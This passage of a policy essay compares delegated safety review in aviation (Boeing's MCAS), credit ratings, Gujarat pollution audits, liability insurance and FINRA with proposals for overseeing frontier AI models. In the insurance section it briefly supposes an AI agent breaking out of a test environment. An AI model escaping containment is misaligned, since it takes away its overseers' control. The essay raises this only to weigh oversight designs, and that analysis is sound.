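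*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA initially kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review but later delegated that review to Boeing. The study came from the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which the FAA commissioned from American experts and nine foreign aviation authorities. One of the main documents was the functional hazard assessment, in which engineers work out what would happen if a function failed and how serious that would be. The FAA received only a summary, too late to influence the design. The assumptions about how pilots would react were in Boeing's internal papers.

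Boeing also failed to update the certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed version of MCAS. After the redesign, it did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more components failed. Its descriptions of MCAS were scattered across several documents, many of them revisions of documents for the previous 737. Even if the FAA had delegated none of the review, its engineers would have struggled to see how powerful the software had become.

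According to Courthouse News, the transportation department's inspector general found that FAA staff who took part in flight tests had learned of the changes to MCAS, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft had not. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that the inspector general also faulted Boeing for not submitting documents about the changes.

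The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On both flights that crashed, an angle-of-attack sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. On the first, a Lion Air flight, it did so more than 20 times while the pilots fought to keep control.

### Pressure on the designees

Boeing's designees noticed some of the flaws that contributed to the crashes. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, a designee raised concerns about faulty sensor data and whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Colleagues, particularly test pilots, discounted the concerns. Boeing made minor adjustments and concluded that there was no real violation of a requirement. The House committee found that nobody passed these concerns to the FAA.

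In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its designees, and a whistleblower later gave the survey to the committee. Among respondents, 39 percent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured perceptions, so it cannot show how many findings the pressure changed. But a reviewer who is afraid to report pressure is unlikely to delay a billion-dollar programme over a doubtful case. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also reported signs of undue pressure on the MAX's designees.

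The FAA already knew that some designees had divided loyalties. In a 2015 settlement that covered 13 enforcement cases, Boeing paid $12 million and agreed that the two most senior people in its ODA unit would stop advocating for the company. Two years later, a designee learned that most MAX aircraft lacked a working alert to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The designee accepted Boeing's plan to delay the fix until 2020 and did not tell the FAA. The alert was not safety-critical, but the approved design required it. Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert by the time of the first crash.

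The FAA could also be slow to remove a bad designee. In one case, it decided not to renew a designee's appointment more than three years after it first had concerns about the designee's work.

### Failures of design, delegation and oversight

The basic faults in MCAS came from Boeing's design decisions, not from delegation. Boeing chose to rely on one sensor, let the software activate repeatedly and kept pilots unaware that it existed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the House committee that when he approved the redesign he did not know about the single sensor, the repeated activation or the bad simulator result. Since Boeing had not explained the software to its own chief engineer, it would have had trouble explaining it to any reviewer.

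The FAA also did a poor job of reviewing the work it did not delegate. After batteries caught fire on Boeing's 787 in 2013, the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that Boeing's safety assessment had been incomplete and that the FAA had missed this in its review. FAA managers sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, including on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's protection against lightning. In a survey of the agency's safety staff, 56 percent of respondents in the certification service said that external pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so, but the cases of overruled experts are consistent with their answers.

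The FAA remained open to influence even after the crashes, when it was under intense public scrutiny. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The tests were part of the work to return the MAX to service.

Still, delegation probably made a difference. At least four designees knew about the ten-second test result. If four FAA engineers had known, one of them might well have questioned the assumption that pilots would respond in four seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. By delegating the safety documents, the agency gave up one of its best chances to learn more.

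The rules also had gaps. To test how the MAX handled with its stabilizer out of position, Boeing used three seconds of movement at 0.2 degrees per second. An MCAS failure could move the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, and the pilots might need much longer than three seconds to stop it. The FAA also certified the MAX under its Changed Product Rule, which limits review of a new version of an old aircraft mainly to the changed parts and the areas they affect. The review team thought that this rule worked for separate changes but that it missed how they could combine.

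### The defence of delegation

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) concluded in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. The House committee's leading Republicans had already made the same point (Air Freight News, *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement*, 2020), blaming assumptions that the FAA and Boeing now had to reconsider. This is a reasonable defence of many of the people involved, but it makes the process look worse, because officials could follow it and still misunderstand the software they were certifying.

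The safety record is a stronger argument. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death in about 90 million flights, but this figure leaves out both MAX crashes, which involved American-certified aircraft flown by foreign airlines. Good pilots, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed to the record. It therefore shows that extensive delegation is compatible with a very low accident rate, but not how much delegation helped or harmed safety.

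The FAA also lacks the staff to do the work itself. Replacing 1,500 designees would require many times the 24 engineers who oversaw Boeing, even if most designees spent only part of their time on FAA work. Many of the people with the right knowledge already work for manufacturers. Most aviation authorities delegate for similar reasons, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review considered this much delegation safe if the agency is sufficiently involved. But the staff shortage also weakens the FAA's supervision. In 2015, the inspector general found that the FAA's checks on ODA units often turned up paperwork errors rather than dangers. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, unions representing its staff warned that audits after certification were unlikely to find unsafe features.

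It is unclear how much time delegation saves. The MAX took four years and eight months from application to certificate, but no comparable aircraft went through a purely public review. None of the inquiries had two groups of designees judge the same design, so there is also no measure of how consistent their judgments are.

### The 2020 law and the door plug accident

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law requires the FAA to approve individual members of a large aircraft manufacturer's ODA unit, so Boeing can no longer appoint them on its own. It also bars managers from interfering with designees' work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the aircraft without a pilot's command, a requirement that would have covered MCAS.

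Two months later the committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, promised to push the FAA to implement the law without delay, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021). He was responding to the Department of Transportation OIG's audit, which found that Boeing's ODA structure still did not ensure that designees were independent enough. The inspector general made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted them all. The audit's web page lists two as still open, including one to update the Changed Product Rule.

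On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had left out the four bolts that should have held the panel. This was a failure of production rather than design, and it suggests that public inspection is not enough on its own. Since 2019 the FAA had itself issued the airworthiness certificate that each new MAX needs before delivery. Its inspectors approved this aircraft with the bolts missing, which the cabin wall would have hidden from view.

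An expert panel required by the 2020 law reported the following month. It found a disconnect on safety between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the company. Boeing had reorganized its ODA unit to give ordinary managers less control over designees, but the panel thought designees could still face retaliation.

After the accident the FAA limited production of the MAX to 38 aircraft a month, a cap it raised to 42 in October 2025. It also renewed Boeing's ODA for three years from June 2025. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates again for the MAX and the 787, in alternate weeks with the FAA's own inspectors. The agency can therefore compare the faults that airlines later find in aircraft from Boeing's weeks and from its own, a direct way to measure false passes that few delegated schemes have.

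### Amodei's proposal for frontier AI

On 10 June 2026 Amodei published an essay about how governments should respond to rapid progress in AI. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. He wants regulation modelled on agencies like the FAA. Models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to undergo testing by a qualified third party for four dangers:

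- hacking
- biological weapons
- loss of human control
- automated research that could make the other dangers worse

The government could then block or reverse a model's release if the risks were unacceptable. Amodei would limit this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism. Developers would also have to secure their models against theft and promptly report serious incidents.

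In the essay, Amodei says that either an agency similar to the FAA or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects could do the testing. He calls the second approach "regulatory markets". His proposal is therefore compatible with delegated review, as long as the state keeps the power to block a release. He does not discuss how the FAA delegates. An evaluator independent of the developer would differ clearly from ODA, under which the manufacturer's employees make most of the findings.

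Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's plan went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicts that critics will accuse the company of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. However, a threshold based on computing power would exempt most small developers, and the government could also block Anthropic's models.

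### How far the aviation comparison holds

The FAA's power to stop a product, which AI evaluators lack, is the part of its system that would transfer most easily to AI. Its power to reverse an approval would transfer only in part. The FAA could ground the MAX, and a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model whose files the public has downloaded. An agency must also be willing to use these powers. The FAA let the MAX keep flying for more than four months after the Lion Air crash and grounded it only after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

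Designees can follow airworthiness standards that the FAA has built up over decades, but frontier AI has no comparable standards. Amodei admits that a fixed list of requirements can work badly for AI. Anthropic found with its own voluntary safety policy that minor rules could take up most of its compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks were not on the list. In this respect a frontier model is more like MCAS than the rest of the aircraft, because MCAS was new software and the existing standards did not cover how it would interact with other systems and with the pilots. The Joint Authorities Technical Review warned that as systems become more complex, a product can comply with every rule and still be unsafe.

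Aircraft also have longer design cycles than AI models. The FAA had almost five years to review the MAX and still missed a change that Boeing made in the final year. AI evaluators often have days, and developers also make late changes, as OpenAI did to GPT-5.5's safeguards. A reviewer would need either to approve one fixed version or to recheck every significant change. The Changed Product Rule shows the danger of checking updates less thoroughly. If a law required a thorough review of new models but only a brief review of updates, developers would have a reason to present a new model as an update, much as Boeing presented MCAS as an addition to an older system.

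Aviation regulators also learn from experience much faster than an overseer of AI would. American airlines make more than 10 million flights a year, and public investigators explain serious accidents in detail. The two MAX crashes exposed the fault in MCAS within months. The AI overseer would have a handful of releases a year to learn from, and some of the harm might be hard to trace to a model.

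The designees' silence may be the most useful warning for AI. People inside Boeing had found evidence of the danger, but they had no duty to report it and had to go through the company's managers to reach the regulator. Evaluators who work inside AI companies, as Accenture's do at Anthropic, could end up in the same position. A law that relied on them could require them to report directly to the public overseer any test result that contradicts a developer's safety case, even if the model complied with every rule.

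## Who chooses and pays the reviewer: credit ratings and the Gujarat audit experiment

Boeing's designees depended on Boeing for their jobs while checking its aircraft. An outside reviewer has more freedom, but one chosen and paid by the developer can still lose future business by refusing to approve a model. A regulator can weaken the incentive to approve by choosing the reviewer, controlling the payment and checking the work. American credit ratings illustrate the problem, because issuers choose and pay the rating agencies. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested all three remedies together.

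### When a false pass pays

Suppose a developer asks a licensed reviewer, Alder, to approve a model that does not meet the standard. If Alder cares only about money, it gains from a false pass when

F > p × L

Here F is the future fees Alder would lose by refusing, p is the chance that somebody discovers the false pass, and L is what Alder would lose if they did. For example, refusing might cost Alder $6 million in fees over the next few years. A false pass might have a 5 percent chance of discovery, which would cost Alder $40 million because it would lose its licence and its other clients. The expected penalty is then $2 million, so a false pass leaves Alder $4 million better off on average.

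The table below varies the arrangement but keeps the loss from discovery at $40 million.

| Arrangement | Fees lost by refusing | Chance of discovery | Average gain from a false pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays Alder | $6 million | 5% | $4 million |
| Same, but the overseer back-checks a fifth of approvals | $6 million | 24% | −$3.6 million |
| Same, but the back-checks miss half of false passes | $6 million | 14.5% | $0.2 million |
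| Overseer assigns Alder, without back-checks | None | 5% | −$2 million |
| Overseer assigns Alder, but the developer can offer it other work | $3 million | 5% | $1 million |

Back-checks work by raising the chance that a false pass is discovered, so they depend on how well the back-checkers do their job. With these numbers, a reviewer does better by being honest once that chance exceeds 15 percent. If back-checkers miss half of the false passes, the chance stays just below that threshold.

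When reviewers are assigned, a developer can't take away a reviewer's future fees. Paying reviewers from a central fund does little by itself, because a developer that picks its reviewer still decides who gets the next fee. Combined with assignment, a central fund stops the developer from delaying payment or adding a bonus. It also lets the overseer set a generous fee, so that a reviewer has more to lose if it loses its licence.

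The number of clients a reviewer has also affects how easily it can be deterred. Suppose its clients are all worth the same to it, and the worst it faces is losing them all. A reviewer with 100 clients would risk all 100 by going easy on one client to keep it, so a 1 percent chance of discovery is enough to deter it. With only four clients, the chance would have to be 25 percent. Frontier AI has only a handful of large developers, so its reviewers would need to face a high chance of discovery.

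### How issuers came to pay for credit ratings

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Standard & Poor's (S&P) ratings run from AAA down to D, for a borrower that has defaulted, and those from BBB up count as investment grade. American regulators gave these private opinions legal force. Some investors are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds, and the capital that banks and insurers must keep depends on the ratings of the bonds they own. White (2010), in *Markets*, describes this as regulators outsourcing their judgements to the rating agencies.

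Many of these rules counted only ratings from agencies that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognized. The SEC created this status in 1975, first recognizing Moody's, S&P and Fitch, and added just four more firms over the next 25 years, according to the Mercatus Center. By the end of 2000, mergers had left only the original three. The SEC set no criteria for recognition and let the agencies choose their own methods. This delegation was looser than the FCC's or the FDA's because the state did not write the standard that the private reviewers applied.

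Credit rating agencies originally charged investors, a practice John Moody introduced in 1909. In the early 1970s they began charging issuers, the companies and other organizations that sell bonds. Becker and Milbourn (2011) note in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that the photocopier may have been one reason, because it let investors share ratings without paying. By 2008 S&P charged most corporate issuers up to 0.0425 percent of a bond's value, or $212,500 for a bond of $500 million. Charging issuers meant that the agencies' paying customers wanted high ratings rather than the accurate ones investors wanted.

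The conflict was especially serious for mortgage securities. Banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the repayments, and the claims paid first usually got the highest rating. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a statement that in some sectors the market "actually penalizes quality". Issuers in those sectors gave the work to whichever agency would grant the top rating with the least added protection against losses.

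Then house prices fell and borrowers defaulted. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 later lost that rating. Banks and other institutions had relied on these ratings partly because regulators told them to, so the agencies' mistakes did far more damage than a bad forecast normally would.

The agencies may have misjudged the housing market, but there is evidence that money influenced their ratings too. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of one agency's ratings of securities built from other debts. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between their ratings predicted later downgrades. Another study compared ratings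 of the same companies by an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, as the formula predicts.

### Competition among reviewers

Many policymakers thought more competition would make ratings more reliable. Becker and Milbourn tested this using the growth of Fitch, which issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in the typical industry in 1997 but about a third by 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than others, so Becker and Milbourn could see whether Moody's and S&P changed their ratings more where competition had increased more.

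Ratings rose and became less informative as competition from Fitch increased. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, about one in five firms had a rating one step higher than expected, or one in nine after allowing for differences between firms and changes in their finances. In one analysis, firms below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade firms to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

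Fitch chose where to expand, so competition may not have caused all of this. For example, Fitch might have grown fastest in industries where defaults were hardest to predict. But ordinary accounting figures predicted defaults just as well where Fitch had a large share. The increase in ratings was also larger for heavily indebted firms, which have the most to gain from a better rating. Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is that competition reduced the agencies' future profits, so a good reputation became less valuable, which corresponds to a fall in L in the formula.

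Competition can also bias the results even when every reviewer is honest. Suppose three reviewers each independently approve an unsafe model by mistake 10 percent of the time. A developer that can try all three and publish only the best result has a 27 percent chance of getting an unsafe model approved. Economists call this ratings shopping when bond issuers do it. Becker and Milbourn cite economic models that predict more shopping when securities are complex, and more inflated ratings when more investors take ratings at face value.

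Several studies have found little evidence of ratings shopping in corporate bonds, probably because Moody's and S&P publish a rating for nearly every such bond whether or not the issuer pays. But the issuer of a mortgage security can prevent an unwelcome rating by withholding the information an agency needs. A developer can do the same with an unreleased model, so the experience with mortgage securities is more relevant to AI.

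Other research is more encouraging about reputation. Becker and Milbourn cite a 2003 study by Covitz and Harrison, which found that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002. When S&P began to compete with A.M. Best, which rated insurance companies, the ratings became more informative. Competition also seems to have helped among stock analysts. But investors pay indirectly for the analysts' recommendations they use, and short-term forecasts soon prove right or wrong, whereas a bond may not mature for 10 or 20 years. Reputation would probably be a weak safeguard for AI wherever mistakes take a long time to come to light.

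Car inspections show the effect of competition in a market where reviewers cannot compete on price. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 private stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state sets the rules and the fee, and drivers choose and pay the station. Most stations also do repairs or sell other services, so they want drivers to come back. A driver whose car failed was 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the next year.

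Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. This is a small effect, but only 7 percent of cars failed, so each extra rival let through about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. Nobody retested the cars, so the study inferred leniency from the pattern of passes:

- Stations that tested only their own organization's vehicles did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours.
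- The effect was strong for older cars, whose tests were easier to manipulate, and close to zero for newer ones.
- It was also close to zero for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations.

It is hard to think of an innocent explanation that fits all three findings. New stations responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established stations did, probably because they needed customers and could not attract them with lower prices. Supervision did not remove the problem. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, at least one for every station, and revoked 66 licences.

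### Assigned auditors in Gujarat

After the financial crisis, Congress considered taking the choice of rating agency away from issuers. In May 2010 the Senate approved an amendment by Senator Al Franken, under which a board overseen by the SEC would have assigned an agency to rate each new mortgage security or similar product. The final Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to study the problem first, and the SEC never adopted the scheme. Coffee (2010) argued that piecemeal reforms could not remove the conflict of interest. One of his alternatives was to make the agencies depend on fees from investors again.

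Issuers still pay the major agencies for their ratings. Two SEC advisory committees were examining this arrangement again just before the pandemic, according to the Progressive Policy Institute. When the Federal Reserve then set up a programme to buy corporate bonds, it used the major agencies' ratings to decide which bonds qualified.

Researchers tested assignment in Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required outside audits of plants that could pollute heavily. National laws set minimum pollution standards, which a state regulator enforces. The plants choose and pay private auditors, who take readings on three visits a year and report to the regulator. The regulator can close a plant or withdraw an auditor's certification, and no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that should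 have cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

The experiment by Duflo and colleagues covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. In 2009 they randomly selected about half of the plants for a new system, which ran for two years and had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
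2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

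For comparison, the researchers back-checked some of the other plants, which kept the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the back-checks found that 59 percent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

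The new system reduced these false passes by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants that had not chosen them. This is strong evidence that the old system, rather than a lack of skill, caused most of the false reports.

Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of this difference, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits the way the regulator punished plants, which gave the worst polluters the most reason to respond to better audits. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities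 in more than 70 percent of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent when it was just over the limit.

Because the researchers introduced the new system as a package, they could not measure how much each part contributed. Auditors reported more pollution as soon as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. But all the assigned auditors got it at once, so there was no randomized comparison. The researchers tentatively estimated benefits of $7,300 per plant, at a cost of $1,300. They also warned that the effects could fade over time, for instance if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

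### Reviewers with a handful of very large clients

Rating agencies and car inspectors have many more clients than a reviewer of frontier models would. The fee for a $500 million bond was less than a ten-thousandth of Moody's revenue in 2007, and a garage can survive the loss of one driver. Yet agencies and inspectors both became more lenient when they faced more competition. A reviewer that earned a quarter of its income from one developer would have a much stronger reason to be lenient. Tech Policy Press warns that many organizations that assess AI are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess. On the other hand, a reviewer with only a few large clients is easier to supervise. An AI overseer could read every report on a frontier model, whereas no regulator can closely examine 28 million car tests.

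The behaviour of new stations in New York is a particular worry for AI because, if a legislature licensed several new reviewers at once, they would all be looking for their first clients among the same few developers. New York's experience also suggests that fixing their fees would not stop reviewers from competing to be lenient, because developers could still choose the one most likely to approve.

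Assignment would address this more directly, but Gujarat had 42 auditing firms in the first year of the experiment and hundreds of plants. With only three or four qualified AI reviewers, a developer could guess who might be next and stay on good terms with all of them, perhaps by offering them other work or hiring their staff. Each new reviewer would also need time to learn the developer's systems, which could delay a release. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client takes a lot of work. Longer assignments would save time in AI review, but a long relationship can also make a reviewer more lenient.

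Back-checks would also work differently. If developers released five frontier models a year, checking 20 percent would mean repeating one review a year, and a bonus based on so little evidence would mostly reward luck. But with so few releases, the overseer could repeat every review, at least in part, though it would have to pay for a second team with deep access to each model.

An AI overseer would also need a reliable way to decide who was right when two evaluators disagreed. Gujarat's back-checkers repeated standard chemical measurements, whereas two competent AI evaluators can get different results because they set up a test differently. The back-checkers also arrived unannounced, unlike the auditors who certified PIP's breast implants. The overseer could get some of the same benefit by requiring developers to keep an unchanged copy of each approved model and its safeguards, which a second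 team could test later without warning.

### Compulsory insurance as an alternative

Another way to change the incentive is to make the reviewer pay when it is wrong. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes doing this with liability insurance in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026). He objects to proposals such as the federal FRONTIER Act, under which developers would hire their own licensed reviewers, and would instead require developers to carry insurance against the harm they cause to others. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims. Insurers would assess the developers, or hire evaluators to do it, and could demand safety improvements as a condition of coverage. A developer that no insurer would cover could not lawfully operate.

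An insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay for the resulting harm, even if nobody shows that its review was careless. If it overestimates the risk, it may lose the client to a competitor. Competition should therefore reward accuracy rather than leniency, at least for harms that are reasonably likely to happen while the policy is in force.

Weil's main historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of electrical goods and other products. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but Weil thinks the arrangement still works because buyers are usually the people a product could hurt, so they demand safety. A frontier model, however, can harm people who have never used it. Insurers may also pay for safety work that no single company would fund. A blog post from the Institute for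 Law & AI gives the example of a fire insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood and benefits when one fire-resistant house protects the others.

Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance is unlikely to work without liability. If courts rarely held developers responsible, insurers would have few claims to pay and little reason to examine the models closely.

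Insurers would also have to set prices with almost no history of losses. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had much of an accident record. They could base premiums on a model's computing power, test results and uses, and charge more when they have little evidence, which would reward developers for sharing information. Some insurers already cover smaller AI risks, and Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018.

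But other insurers are trying to avoid covering AI risks. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press, which cites the Financial Times. Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* reports that new standard forms for excluding AI from policies took effect in January 2026. Even if a law requires developers to buy insurance, insurers can refuse to sell it to them.

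One difficulty is that insurers know too little about what they would be covering. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that they cannot see which models their clients use or whether the safety controls clients describe exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a good way to verify such claims. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that independent verification of frontier models would make an insurance market possible. If so, insurers would still need specialist reviewers, but they could choose and pay those reviewers themselves instead of leaving this to the developer.

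Catastrophic losses are the hardest problem. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its insurer covers up to $2 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payment is only $2 million, so it would have little reason to spend much on prevention. Weil accepts that private insurers cannot cover losses on this scale, and notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

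There are several proposals for covering more of the loss:

- Oxford Law Blogs (2025) discusses making all frontier developers share the losses that exceed one developer's insurance, which would give them a reason to monitor one another. American nuclear operators already share some of the cost of an accident at any reactor.
- Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government programme that would charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on computing power. That would be simple to administer, but a fee based only on computing power would not reward a developer for better safeguards.
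- AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds. Investors would put up money in advance and receive regular payments from the developer, but lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster occurred.

Weil would also make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. He would keep public oversight of the extreme risks that premiums do not reflect, which weakens one of his main arguments for insurance, that the government would not need to judge which models are safe. Extreme risks are a large part of the reason for reviewing frontier models before release, so the government would still need experts for the hardest judgements.

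Weil answers that the precautions that prevent ordinary losses, such as better security and containment, also make catastrophes less likely. That is plausible for an AI agent that breaks out of a test environment, because smaller incidents of the same kind lead to claims. It is less convincing for biological weapons. A safeguard that stops a model from helping someone make one might not prevent any ordinary claims, so an insurer would have little financial reason to require it.

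## FINRA and the proposed standards body for frontier AI

Where several reviewers compete, a developer can look for the most lenient one. American brokerage firms do not have this choice, because a firm that wants to trade securities for the public generally has to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private non-profit that writes rules for brokers, decides which firms may enter the business, and can fine or expel them. Its member firms fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning one without the government.

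### One firm's application

Suppose a new firm, Larch Securities, wants to sell bonds to small investors. It sends FINRA a business plan, an ownership chart, its procedures for supervising staff and evidence of where its money comes from. As FINRA's *After You Apply* explains, staff first check whether the application is complete enough to review. If it is not, Larch has five days to correct it. If Larch misses that deadline, FINRA rejects the application, keeps $500 of the fee and treats it as never filed.

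If the application is complete enough, staff have 30 days to decide what else they need. Larch then has 60 days to answer the first request and 30 days for each later one. If it misses a deadline without a good reason, its application lapses. FINRA may offer a fast track to a simple, low-risk firm that agrees to answer sooner.

FINRA judges Larch against the 14 standards in its admission rule, *1014. Department Decision*. Most concern the firm's ability to run a brokerage properly, including its capital, records, computer systems and training. A supervisor, for example, should have at least one year of direct experience or two years in a related field. If one of Larch's brokers once settled a case with a state regulator, FINRA presumes that it should refuse the application, and Larch has to show that it nevertheless meets all 14 standards.

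Every applicant has to attend an interview. FINRA must decide within 30 days of the interview, or of receiving any further documents. It can admit Larch, refuse it, or admit it with restrictions, such as closer supervision of the broker with the settlement. A restriction also binds anyone who later buys the firm, unless FINRA or the SEC lifts it.

If FINRA refuses to admit Larch, the firm can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, a committee within FINRA, and then to the SEC. The SEC can order FINRA to admit the firm, and Larch can challenge the SEC's decision in a federal appeals court. But the refusal takes effect immediately and normally stays in force during the appeal.

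The whole review should take no more than 180 days. If FINRA is late, Larch can complain to FINRA's board, which can allow up to 90 more days, but the application never succeeds by default. The *FINRA NMA Guide* by InnReg, a consultancy that helps firms apply, estimates that FINRA may decide simple applications within 100 days but often takes longer over new kinds of business. A frontier developer would almost always be a new kind of business.

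The 180-day limit may also make FINRA's reviews look faster than they are. If FINRA rejects an incomplete application and the firm files again, the 180 days start over and the time spent on the first filing isn't counted. According to InvestmentNews' *FINRA streamlines new member application process* (2026), FINRA introduced a redesigned application form in April 2026, which may reduce incomplete filings.

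A refusal rate would be a poor measure of how strict FINRA is, because a weak applicant can withdraw or let its application lapse, and FINRA does not treat a lapse as a decision on the merits. FINRA must also explain every refusal and restriction in detail, citing the standard the firm failed, but it does not have to give such an explanation when it admits a firm without conditions. An outsider would therefore have much more to read when looking for firms that were wrongly refused or restricted than when looking for firms that were wrongly admitted.

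### Fees, board seats and leniency

FINRA's monopoly removes one cause of leniency. Larch cannot take its application to a more lenient competitor, and FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so losing one firm's fees would barely affect it. The remaining danger is that FINRA will favour the industry as a whole, or the largest firms in it.

Members have a financial interest in how FINRA is run. According to Quadrant Regulatory's *FINRA Announces 2025 Regulatory Fee Rebate*, its board approved a $100 million rebate of 2025 fees, mainly because heavy trading had raised FINRA's income. The board could have spent that money on more examiners, though returning spare money is not evidence of capture.

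Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of serving brokerage firms rather than investors, and that whistleblowers say it does little about problem brokers at major firms. Brad Bennett, who once ran FINRA's enforcement department, thinks its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them from time to time than to comply.

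FINRA has the power to label high-risk firms "restricted". It gave no firm the label in the first year, but SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 that it thought should have received it. SLCG used only public information, and it is not neutral because it advises law firms that bring and defend securities cases. Bennett's criticism carries more weight because he saw the cases from inside. All of this evidence concerns firms FINRA had already admitted, so it doesn't show how often FINRA admits firms it should have refused.

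FINRA's main safeguard is a board on which public governors must outnumber industry representatives. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, report continuing concern about "composition drift", in which the public members' conflicts of interest change and pull the board away from public priorities. For example, a public governor might take a paid position at a company that sells services to brokers, which a count of public seats would not reveal.

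### Hassabis's proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Hassabis called on the United States to set up a standards body for frontier AI under federal oversight. Industry would provide most of the funding, which would have to cover world-class experts and large-scale testing. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted independent members to hold a majority and hoped the body would be running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*).

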